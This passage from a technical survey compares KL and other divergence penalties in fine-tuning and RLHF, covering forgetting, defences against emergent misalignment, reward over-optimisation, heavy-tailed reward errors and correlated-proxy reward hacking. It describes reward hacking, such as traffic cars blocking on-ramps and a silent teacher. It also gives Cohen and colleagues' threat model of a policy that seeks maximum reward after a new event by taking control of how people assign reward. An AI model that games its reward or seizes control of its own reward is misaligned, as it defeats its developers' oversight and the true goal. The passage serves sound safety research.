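To test whether KL causes forgetting or only predicts it, Shenfeld and colleagues controlled the KL directly. They computed "oracle" labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the original network's probabilities. In the example above, these are the five even labels in equal shares. Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's trade-off.

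So the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm. But the oracle doesn't isolate the effect of KL, because labels close to what the network already predicts probably require smaller changes of every kind, including to the weights.

The team also explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model without an anchor. Sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the model's own distribution restricted to right answers. Of all distributions that are always right, this one has the lowest reverse KL from the model. For a model that is initially right 40% of the time, that KL is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

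With rewards of 0 and 1, the target of each update is this restricted distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest always-right policy the model can represent if each update fits its target almost exactly and the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form. The set of policies a neural network can represent generally lacks that form. Real training also takes small gradient steps. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, these steps raise the score of a likely right answer faster than that of a rare one. The theorem therefore describes a tendency, and a policy can still lose rare right answers.

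Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL penalty by training Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The penalty made little difference to the trade-off between gains and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They credit the low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning responses that the model generates during training. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion when training on chemistry. Learning only from the model's own correct responses worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that also learned from another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

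Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on samples from the new curve, with reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own samples. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the overlap with the old curve (0.70, against 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning). When the policy had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other largely intact, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A large language model is probably more like the policy with two curves.

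Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the KL explanation. They had each model answer the training questions before any training, kept the correct responses, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model forgot considerably more than under reinforcement learning for a similar gain, although the KL explanation predicts little forgetting because those responses come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Generating fresh responses at the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, substantially reduced the forgetting.

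A likely explanation is that a fixed set of long responses is a tiny sample of the distribution it came from. Training on it repeatedly would teach the model those particular responses, so the model's KL from its starting point would grow after all.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) give the most direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the same Qwen2.5 model on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned model had a larger KL from the original than the supervised model but had forgotten less.

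This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old benchmarks. The latter's reinforcement-learned model was also a further-trained copy of the supervised one, and they give no KL values, so the size of the reversal is unclear. But their result shows that a larger change in outputs on old tasks need not mean lower scores, since a model can, for example, reword its answers and still get them right.

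They looked for the explanation in the model's circuits, the internal components that produce a given behaviour. To find a circuit, they replaced the activations of individual attention heads with activations from an altered question, such as one with its answer key swapped. They counted a head as part of the circuit if replacing its activations moved the model's answer towards the altered question's answer.

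| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | – | – |
| Supervised | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement-learned | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column shows the overlap expected if equally many heads were chosen at random. The supervised model's circuit overlaps with the original's only slightly more than that. However, the team searched for circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the components behind the old abilities.

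Shenfeld and colleagues also compared each trained model's features with the original model's, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models' features. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. The reinforcement-learning model's features stayed strongly dependent on the original's without any dependence anchor. The experiment didn't vary dependence separately, so dependence may accompany retention without causing it.

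KL measured on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting. The evidence that a KL penalty reduces forgetting is much weaker, because most of the models that forgot least in these experiments stayed close to the reference without one.

### Penalising changes among right answers only

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests the correctness-conditioned KL described earlier, which anchors only the mix of right answers. In its experiments with maths followed by chat, the reward came from chat prompts, but every penalty was applied on a stored set of up to 512 maths prompts, so the penalties acted directly on the old task.

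The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests and average reward on chat, both unscaled. "Replay" means training on the reference's correct maths responses without the rest of the conditioned penalty. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Chat training with | 0.6: maths | 0.6: chat | 1.7: maths | 1.7: chat | 4: maths | 4: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before chat training) | 45.9% | −12.9 | 58.6% | −8.9 | 69.8% | −5.1 |
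| No penalty | 4.1% | 74.0 | 35.0% | 37.5 | 56.0% | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4% | 61.1 | 41.2% | 38.3 | 23.6% | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8% | 67.6 | 52.1% | 36.6 | 62.3% | 50.0 |
| Replay of right answers | 36.8% | 69.3 | 52.2% | 36.7 | 62.2% | 51.1 |
| Conditioned KL | 36.4% | 74.4 | 52.5% | 38.1 | 62.2% | 51.3 |

The last three methods preserved almost the same amount of maths performance, but conditioned KL blocked less of the new learning. The difference was clear in the smallest model and slight in the largest. Nearly all the preservation came from rehearsal, the part of the loss that trains on the reference's correct responses. Without it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept only about 4% of the maths performance that unpenalised training destroys.

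Reverse KL did poorly with the largest model, perhaps partly because the team tuned each penalty's strength on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

In theory, a model can lose an ability without incurring any conditioned KL penalty. Suppose the reference gives two right answers to a maths problem probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and chat training reduces them to 0.003 and 0.001. The model is now right 0.4% of the time instead of 40%, but the ratio between the right answers is still three to one, so the penalty is zero. If the proportions among wrong answers also stay the same, full forward KL would be 1.54 nats. The proof that conditioned KL leads to perfect accuracy assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but in this example nothing rewarded correct maths.

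In practice, an implementation detail reduces the problem. For each maths prompt, the method samples eight new responses to estimate the model's current mix of right answers. If all eight are wrong, it trains on the reference's correct responses. That would happen 97% of the time in the example, but in the real runs it happened for 16% of the prompt groups with the smallest model and 3% with the largest. Adding an explicit penalty for lost accuracy didn't consistently preserve more maths ability, and it lowered the chat reward at every model size.

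### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more surprising loss of safety than ordinary forgetting. It is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may later suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need to prevent this without making the models worse at the customers' tasks.

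Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences for this setting in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A language-model judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions (broad misalignment) and to held-out questions from the same domain as the training data (narrow misalignment). They count narrow misalignment as a success because it shows the model learned from the customer's data.

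Two of the defences penalised differences from the original model on the customer's own data, one using KL and the other using the squared distance between features at every fifth layer. Other defences mixed in 5% extra training examples from a dataset of harmless requests. The team either drew these examples at random or chose those whose answers several misaligned models predicted worst relative to an aligned model. They excluded refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. In another variant, the original model wrote its own responses to randomly chosen harmless prompts.

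The last two defences encourage bad behaviour during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations, and inoculation prompting tells the model that it is malicious. The table averages the results over the four datasets, with one run for each.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Narrow misalignment |
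|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Original model's own responses | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the broad misalignment, even though it was never applied to the general questions. This fits the finding that closeness on the new task protects behaviour elsewhere. But the penalty also nearly halved what the model learned from the customer's data. Selected safe examples prevented slightly more of the misalignment without blocking any of that learning.

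Training on the original model's own responses is also a divergence anchor, because training on samples from a reference amounts to minimising forward KL on those prompts. This defence used unrelated harmless prompts instead of the customer's, and it preserved the model's general behaviour without interfering with the new task.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment more than the selected examples did, to 2.8% of answers against 4.5%, but it again blocked more of the narrow learning. Increasing the selected examples to 50% reduced broad misalignment to about 0.3% but required more training compute.

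The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, so it was probably too weak to constrain the model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about feature anchors in general. The shape regulariser and the robot experiments described earlier did change their models.

### What the penalty preserved and what it blocked

A defence can reduce broad misalignment simply by making the model learn less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increases as the loss on the narrow data falls. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and found no meaningful difference in alignment between runs that learned the data equally well. Any penalty that slows learning should therefore look protective.

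Kaczér and colleagues' tests of different KL strengths help to separate the two effects.

| KL strength | Law: broad | Law: narrow | Code: broad | Code: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | <0.1% | 0.6% | <0.1% | 7.5% |

On code, a strength of 0.03 prevented most of the broad harm while the model still learned to write insecure code. On law, no strength did both. The strength that cut broad misalignment by 88% also cut narrow misalignment by 60%. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from blocking the new behaviour.

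The drawback of the KL penalty is clearer on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task that changes the meaning of the operators. If plus and times trade places, for instance, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as without any training. The model could still learn the task with the other defences they tested on it.

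The KL penalty seems to do most harm when the new task contradicts something the model already predicts confidently, as redefined arithmetic does. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the harm. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero, but fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it.

The loss formula doesn't fully explain the failure either. If the original model gave the newly correct token a probability of one in a million, minimizing the combined training loss and penalty at a strength of 0.1 would still raise that probability to about two thirds under reverse KL and 91% under forward KL. Errors accumulate over several steps of arithmetic, but near-zero accuracy suggests that the penalty also slowed training, or that the implementation weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula implies.

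The penalty's strength mattered in reinforcement learning too. On school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1. Persona steering, which had worked well against broad misalignment, left accuracy at 66% at low strength and cut it to 38% at high strength. Mixing in random safe examples did not hurt accuracy.

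The protection a KL penalty provides may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a model kept narrowly misaligned by a KL penalty becomes broadly misaligned after very little further training without it. Soligo and colleagues explain that broad misalignment is the easier solution because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. The penalty keeps the model away from that solution, but the solution remains easier to learn. A company that releases a model's weights can't make later users keep the penalty when they train the model further.

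### Anchoring on stored safety prompts

Even harmless data can weaken safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after fine-tuning on the most upvoted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, though less than after fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this weakening as forgetting and apply methods from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks. In their experiments, safety training is the first task and fine-tuning on the customer's data is the second.

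They tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on maths, sentiment classification and code, both with clean data and with harmful examples mixed in. The methods differ in what they hold in place:

| Method | What it does during the customer's training |
|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety |
| Learning without Forgetting | Penalises changes in the last layer's features on the customer's data |
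| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Penalises changes in the model's logits on stored unsafe prompts |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update |
| MagMax | Makes no change during training, then merges the safety-trained and customer-trained weights |

A-GEM changes the gradient only when the two tasks conflict. Suppose the gradient for the customer's data is (3, −1) and the gradient for the stored safety examples is (0, 2). Their dot product is negative, so a small step using the first gradient would increase the loss on the safety examples. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and uses (3, 0) instead. This protects the average loss on the stored examples if the step is small enough, but it doesn't protect the answer to each prompt.

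Continual-learning methods consistently let fewer harmful requests succeed than ordinary fine-tuning. DER balanced safety and usefulness better than the other continual-learning methods and existing safety defences. It stores unsafe prompts with the safety-trained model's logits for them, and penalises the squared difference between those logits and the new model's. This is a stricter divergence anchor than KL, because if every new logit were 3 higher than the stored one, the KL would be zero but the squared difference would be 9 per logit.

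DER's success fits the earlier argument about constant rules, since it applies a divergence anchor to requests that the model should refuse. The penalty doesn't apply to the customer's prompts, so the model can change its behaviour on them. With poisoned data, however, the harmful examples teach the model to comply with the same kinds of request that the stored prompts teach it to refuse. The company wants the anchor to block that part of the learning.

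## When the reward is wrong

The anchors in the last section protected behaviour that the new training data didn't cover. The KL penalty in RLHF is also meant to limit the harm from errors in the reward. A reward model learns from responses much like the reference's, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when further training keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its preference labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose with the square root of the KL from the starting model, then peaked and fell.

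Wang and colleagues recently trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. The gold score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, by which point the proxy score had risen by 2.80, although the two reward models may use different scales. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, so even a fairly accurate proxy can mislead.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive two limits on the gain in true reward. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a KL of K nats from the reference, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives

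gain ≤ σ√(2K),

so doubling the gain takes at least four times the KL.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, about 2pM of those are usable. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, which leads to

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The largest dataset in the paper had 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts, so p would be about 0.001. The data then support a gain of at most 3.6σ, which a policy could in principle reach with 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data would raise these figures only to 4.2σ and 8.7 nats, so developers who collect more data can loosen the anchor only slightly.

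Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A formula based on the smaller of K and log M explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. Real training often reaches a much higher KL than the formula suggests. For example, Wang and colleagues' GRPO run peaked at 39 nats. Part of that divergence probably came from wording changes that didn't affect quality.

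A dependence anchor sets no comparable limit, so it does worse against ordinary over-optimisation. If a reward model overrates cheerful language, a policy could follow the reference's answers from prompt to prompt but end every one with the same cheerful words. This ending would not change the policy's mutual information with the reference, so the anchor would not discourage it. The KL would be large, because the reference almost never writes such endings.

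### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail too if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

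The theorem assumes that the proxy rewards for the reference model's outputs have a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF.

In a worked example, the proxy reward is true quality plus an error. Quality averages 0.5 and is independent of the error, and the reference's chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. For a high threshold t, the policy gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 1/√t and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions.

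| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Average error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference) | – | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁴ | 1% | about 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | about 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | about 15,000 | 0.0045 | 10¹⁶ |

Average quality is 0.5 in every row because the policy selects answers by their errors alone, yet the average proxy reward rises from 2 to about 15,000. Most of the KL is the share of overrated answers times the logarithm of how much more common they have become. In the 10⁶ row, that is 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.035. The logarithm grows far more slowly than the errors, which grow in proportion to the threshold.

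Lighter tails remove the loophole. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), raising the average error by c in this way would take about c nats of KL divergence for any high threshold x.

The small KL still gives some protection, since a policy within 0.0045 nats of the reference can't be much worse on average. But the proxy reward fails as evidence of improvement. The 0.01% of overrated answers could also be harmful, as in the earlier case of one disaster in 10,000 inputs.

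The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy tail, the sum Z in the exact solution for RLHF is infinite, so the penalised objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit, possibly along with true quality. They worry more about controllers that hold KL at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, because the policy could then raise its reward by trading quality for more extreme errors.

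Their tests suggest that current reward models rarely meet the premise. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with one of the two. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. A search for sequences that a reward model overrates found only modest rewards on extremely unlikely text. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, do have heavy tails. Capping the reward prevents the problem, but capping profits would also train the agent to ignore very large losses.

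Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise average quality to any level. Gao and colleagues, however, saw quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality. They give an example where the errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard bell curve, and errors occur only when quality is between −1 and 1, with a wider spread than quality itself. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then mostly selects large errors. The paper gives the limiting average quality as zero, while direct calculation gives 1, but quality stops improving in either case.

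A stricter divergence limits the rise in average error without requiring light tails. Chi-squared, one of the f-divergences described earlier, averages (p/q − 1)² over the reference's responses. The average error can rise by at most √(chi-squared) times the error's standard deviation under the reference. That standard deviation is 0.87 in the example, so a chi-squared cap of 1 would limit the increase to 0.87 at any threshold.

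*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + chi-squared). In its experiments, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. Some of the tests required artificially heavy tails, because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

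Most dependence anchors would fail here too. Suppose the reference gives each of 16 answers equally often, and the policy matches it except that 0.1% of the time, whatever the prompt, it gives an overrated answer instead. The mutual information falls only from 4 bits to 3.996. The size of this drop depends on how often the policy gives the overrated answer, not on how unlikely the reference was to give it. A dependence anchor therefore has the loophole even with light tails, where KL does not.

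Capping mutual information would not help either. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule that usually picks at random from n numbers drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, but occasionally picks the largest. As n grows, the average value picked can increase without limit while the mutual information between the pick and the numbers stays bounded.

A dependence anchor would do better than KL if it rewarded ordinary correlation between the proxy scores of the policy's answers and those of the reference's answers. A few scores wrong by millions would dominate the variance and push that correlation close to zero, but they would hardly change a rank correlation.

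### When the reference imitates the people one trusts

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the reference itself. A language model used as a reference has usually learned to imitate people, and developers trust the people more than the imitation. Training keeps the KL of the people from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the KL of the policy from the imitator small. Developers also want the KL of the policy from the people to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this.

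For example, suppose a trusted person's coin never lands heads, but an imitator gives heads a probability of 1%. The KL of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the person, because the policy sometimes produces heads. If heads earns a reward, a limit of 1 nat on the policy's KL from the imitator lets the policy raise the probability of heads from 1% to about 36%.

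The problem is worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues assume an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. It halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant in which the person behaves normally until some event happens for the first time, then pursues maximum reward. Both versions have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either.

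The altered version has less weight than the original only because its program is longer. If the change adds 30 bits, the altered version has about a billionth of the original's weight. A policy that starts seeking reward after the event then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits (about 21 nats) over its whole lifetime.

Two more premises make this dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that near-optimal policies have short descriptions, because "search for the actions with the highest total reward" is a short program. They also assume that near-maximal reward is bad, since a capable enough system could best secure it by taking control of how people assign reward. More data helps very little, because as the imitator sees more of the world, the simplest event it hasn't seen grows in complexity more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

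The argument is weakest where it moves from the ideal imitator to real models. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find the harmful policy.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the untrained model wrote the student's. The reward was a classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The team built the policy so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

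With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for more student replies. Almost all the KL came from the first few silent turns. Once the transcript contained several of these, the reference also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little KL. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 84.7% with the 10-nat policy.

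A policy within 10 nats of a reference can, in every conversation, do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the policy was probably further from real people than from the model imitating them. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

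The experiment supports the claim that an imitator assigns simple behaviours enough probability for training to exploit them. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple. The reward was also clearly a poor measure of teaching.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting its KL from the imitator also limits its KL from the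 person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation does worse, even when the reference is the trusted person. A policy with a total variation limit of 0.1 can give 10% probability to an action that the person never takes, whereas a finite KL rules such actions out. The optimal policy within the limit moves probability only towards actions that maximise the flawed reward.

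Dependence does carry over from the imitator to the person. If the policy has a correlation of 0.95 with the imitator, and the imitator has a correlation of 0.95 with the person, the policy's correlation with the person must be at least 0.8. Likewise, if the policy's answer leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the imitator's answer, and the imitator's leaves 0.2 bits about the person's, the policy's leaves at most 0.4 bits about the person's.

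Both guarantees apply only to the kinds of input on which developers measured the dependence, so they don't cover new situations. They also don't help with the coin, because the person's result is constant.

In the teaching experiment, the result would depend on which outputs the anchor compared. A silent teacher's outputs don't depend on the replies the reference gives in its own conversations, so a strong enough dependence anchor would discourage silence at every turn. If the anchor instead used the reference's predictions for the silent transcript, both models would be silent and there would be no dependence to measure.

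### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use dependence and divergence together, but for different purposes. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r in the situations the reference normally encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference.

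One example is a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journey times, which are correlated in normal traffic. A policy trained only on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but stopped the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference's average. The correlation then means that

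proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is an error that, under the reference, has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the reference to the policy can raise the average of e by at most √(chi-squared). If the policy raises the average proxy reward by g, then

true gain ≥ [g − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)] / r.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √(chi-squared) from the proxy reward during training. A better proxy allows a smaller penalty. The bound guarantees an improvement only if training makes its right-hand side positive, which they prove can't be guaranteed in general. Developers also have to estimate r without observing the true reward.

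Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards with correlation r, the least favourable one gives

true gain = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − g²).

The table applies both formulas to the earlier three-answer example, with its rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as the proxy. Gains are in standard deviations.

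| Policy | Proxy gain g | Chi-squared | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain | Guaranteed gain at r = 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain at r = 0.8, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.84 | 4.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Always C | 2.41 | 9.0 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The further the policy moves from the reference, the better the proxy has to be. At r = 0.8, stopping at β = 0.5 is better than always answering C according to the exact formula, even though always answering C earns more proxy reward. Both formulas become positive at the same correlation, so the newer one guarantees larger gains but doesn't guarantee a gain for any additional policies.

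What the penalty compares also matters in simulators, where actions change what happens next. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions but soon produces very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each situation. They estimate the difference with a separate network trained to distinguish one policy's visits from the other's. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing visits is the same as comparing responses.

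They tested both versions in five settings. The table shows true reward, where higher is better. The gridworld is a small artificial test in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Setting | Reference | No anchor | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
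| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The figures for visits use the better of two ways of counting them. Without an anchor, reward hacking was severe in every setting. For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions. In the gridworld, replacing KL with chi-squared on visits made the larger difference. For the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The team also chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it produced, which developers can't do in practice.

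Liu and colleagues train against their exact worst case and choose r by worst-case performance, which doesn't require the true reward. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the worst case and were competitive on true reward. They also found that the older method's network for comparing visits was undertrained, so its policies still reached situations the reference never reaches. Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

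This method uses correlation to describe the reward and divergence to restrain the policy. Replacing the chi-squared penalty with a dependence anchor would remove the guarantee. A policy could replace each of the reference's answers with a different one that the reference never gives and still keep all the mutual information. The assumed correlation doesn't apply to those answers, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

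### Repairing the reward instead

If the penalty exists to contain errors in the reward, a better reward should make it less necessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model before training the policy. For each prompt, they sample up to 64 responses and pick the one the reward model scores highest. They then train the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still fitting the human preference data. This tends to lower scores that the data don't support.

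They tested this on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | With KL penalty: KL (nats) | Without penalty: win rate | Without penalty: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty severely hurt performance with the ordinary reward but improved it with the pessimistic one, so a large KL from the reference does not always indicate reward hacking. But the best result without a penalty was only 0.6 points above the best with one, so on this task the pessimistic reward replaced the penalty without improving much on it. The advantage was larger for film reviews, where the true reward was known. There, the pessimistic reward without a penalty scored 98.3, against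 91.8 for the ordinary reward with one.

Xu and colleagues measured only the task they trained on, and a KL of 114 nats is too large to guarantee anything useful about other behaviour on those prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show which other abilities the model kept.

Wang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and allow for its errors during training. They consider every reward within a set distance of the learned one and minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is a policy's shortfall from the best policy for the same reward. A common alternative is to pick the policy with the best worst-case reward.

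Suppose two answers have learned scores of 2 and 1, and the errors in the scores could total up to 2. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each answer a probability of 0.5, even though one scored higher. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 0.75 and the other 0.25. In practice, the method adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives.

No run in the comparison includes a KL penalty in the objective. The regret method's gold score peaked 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case reward. Quality can still decline if training continues past the peak, so developers need an independent measure to know when to stop.

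KL also remains part of the method, because the allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that holds for every positive λ:

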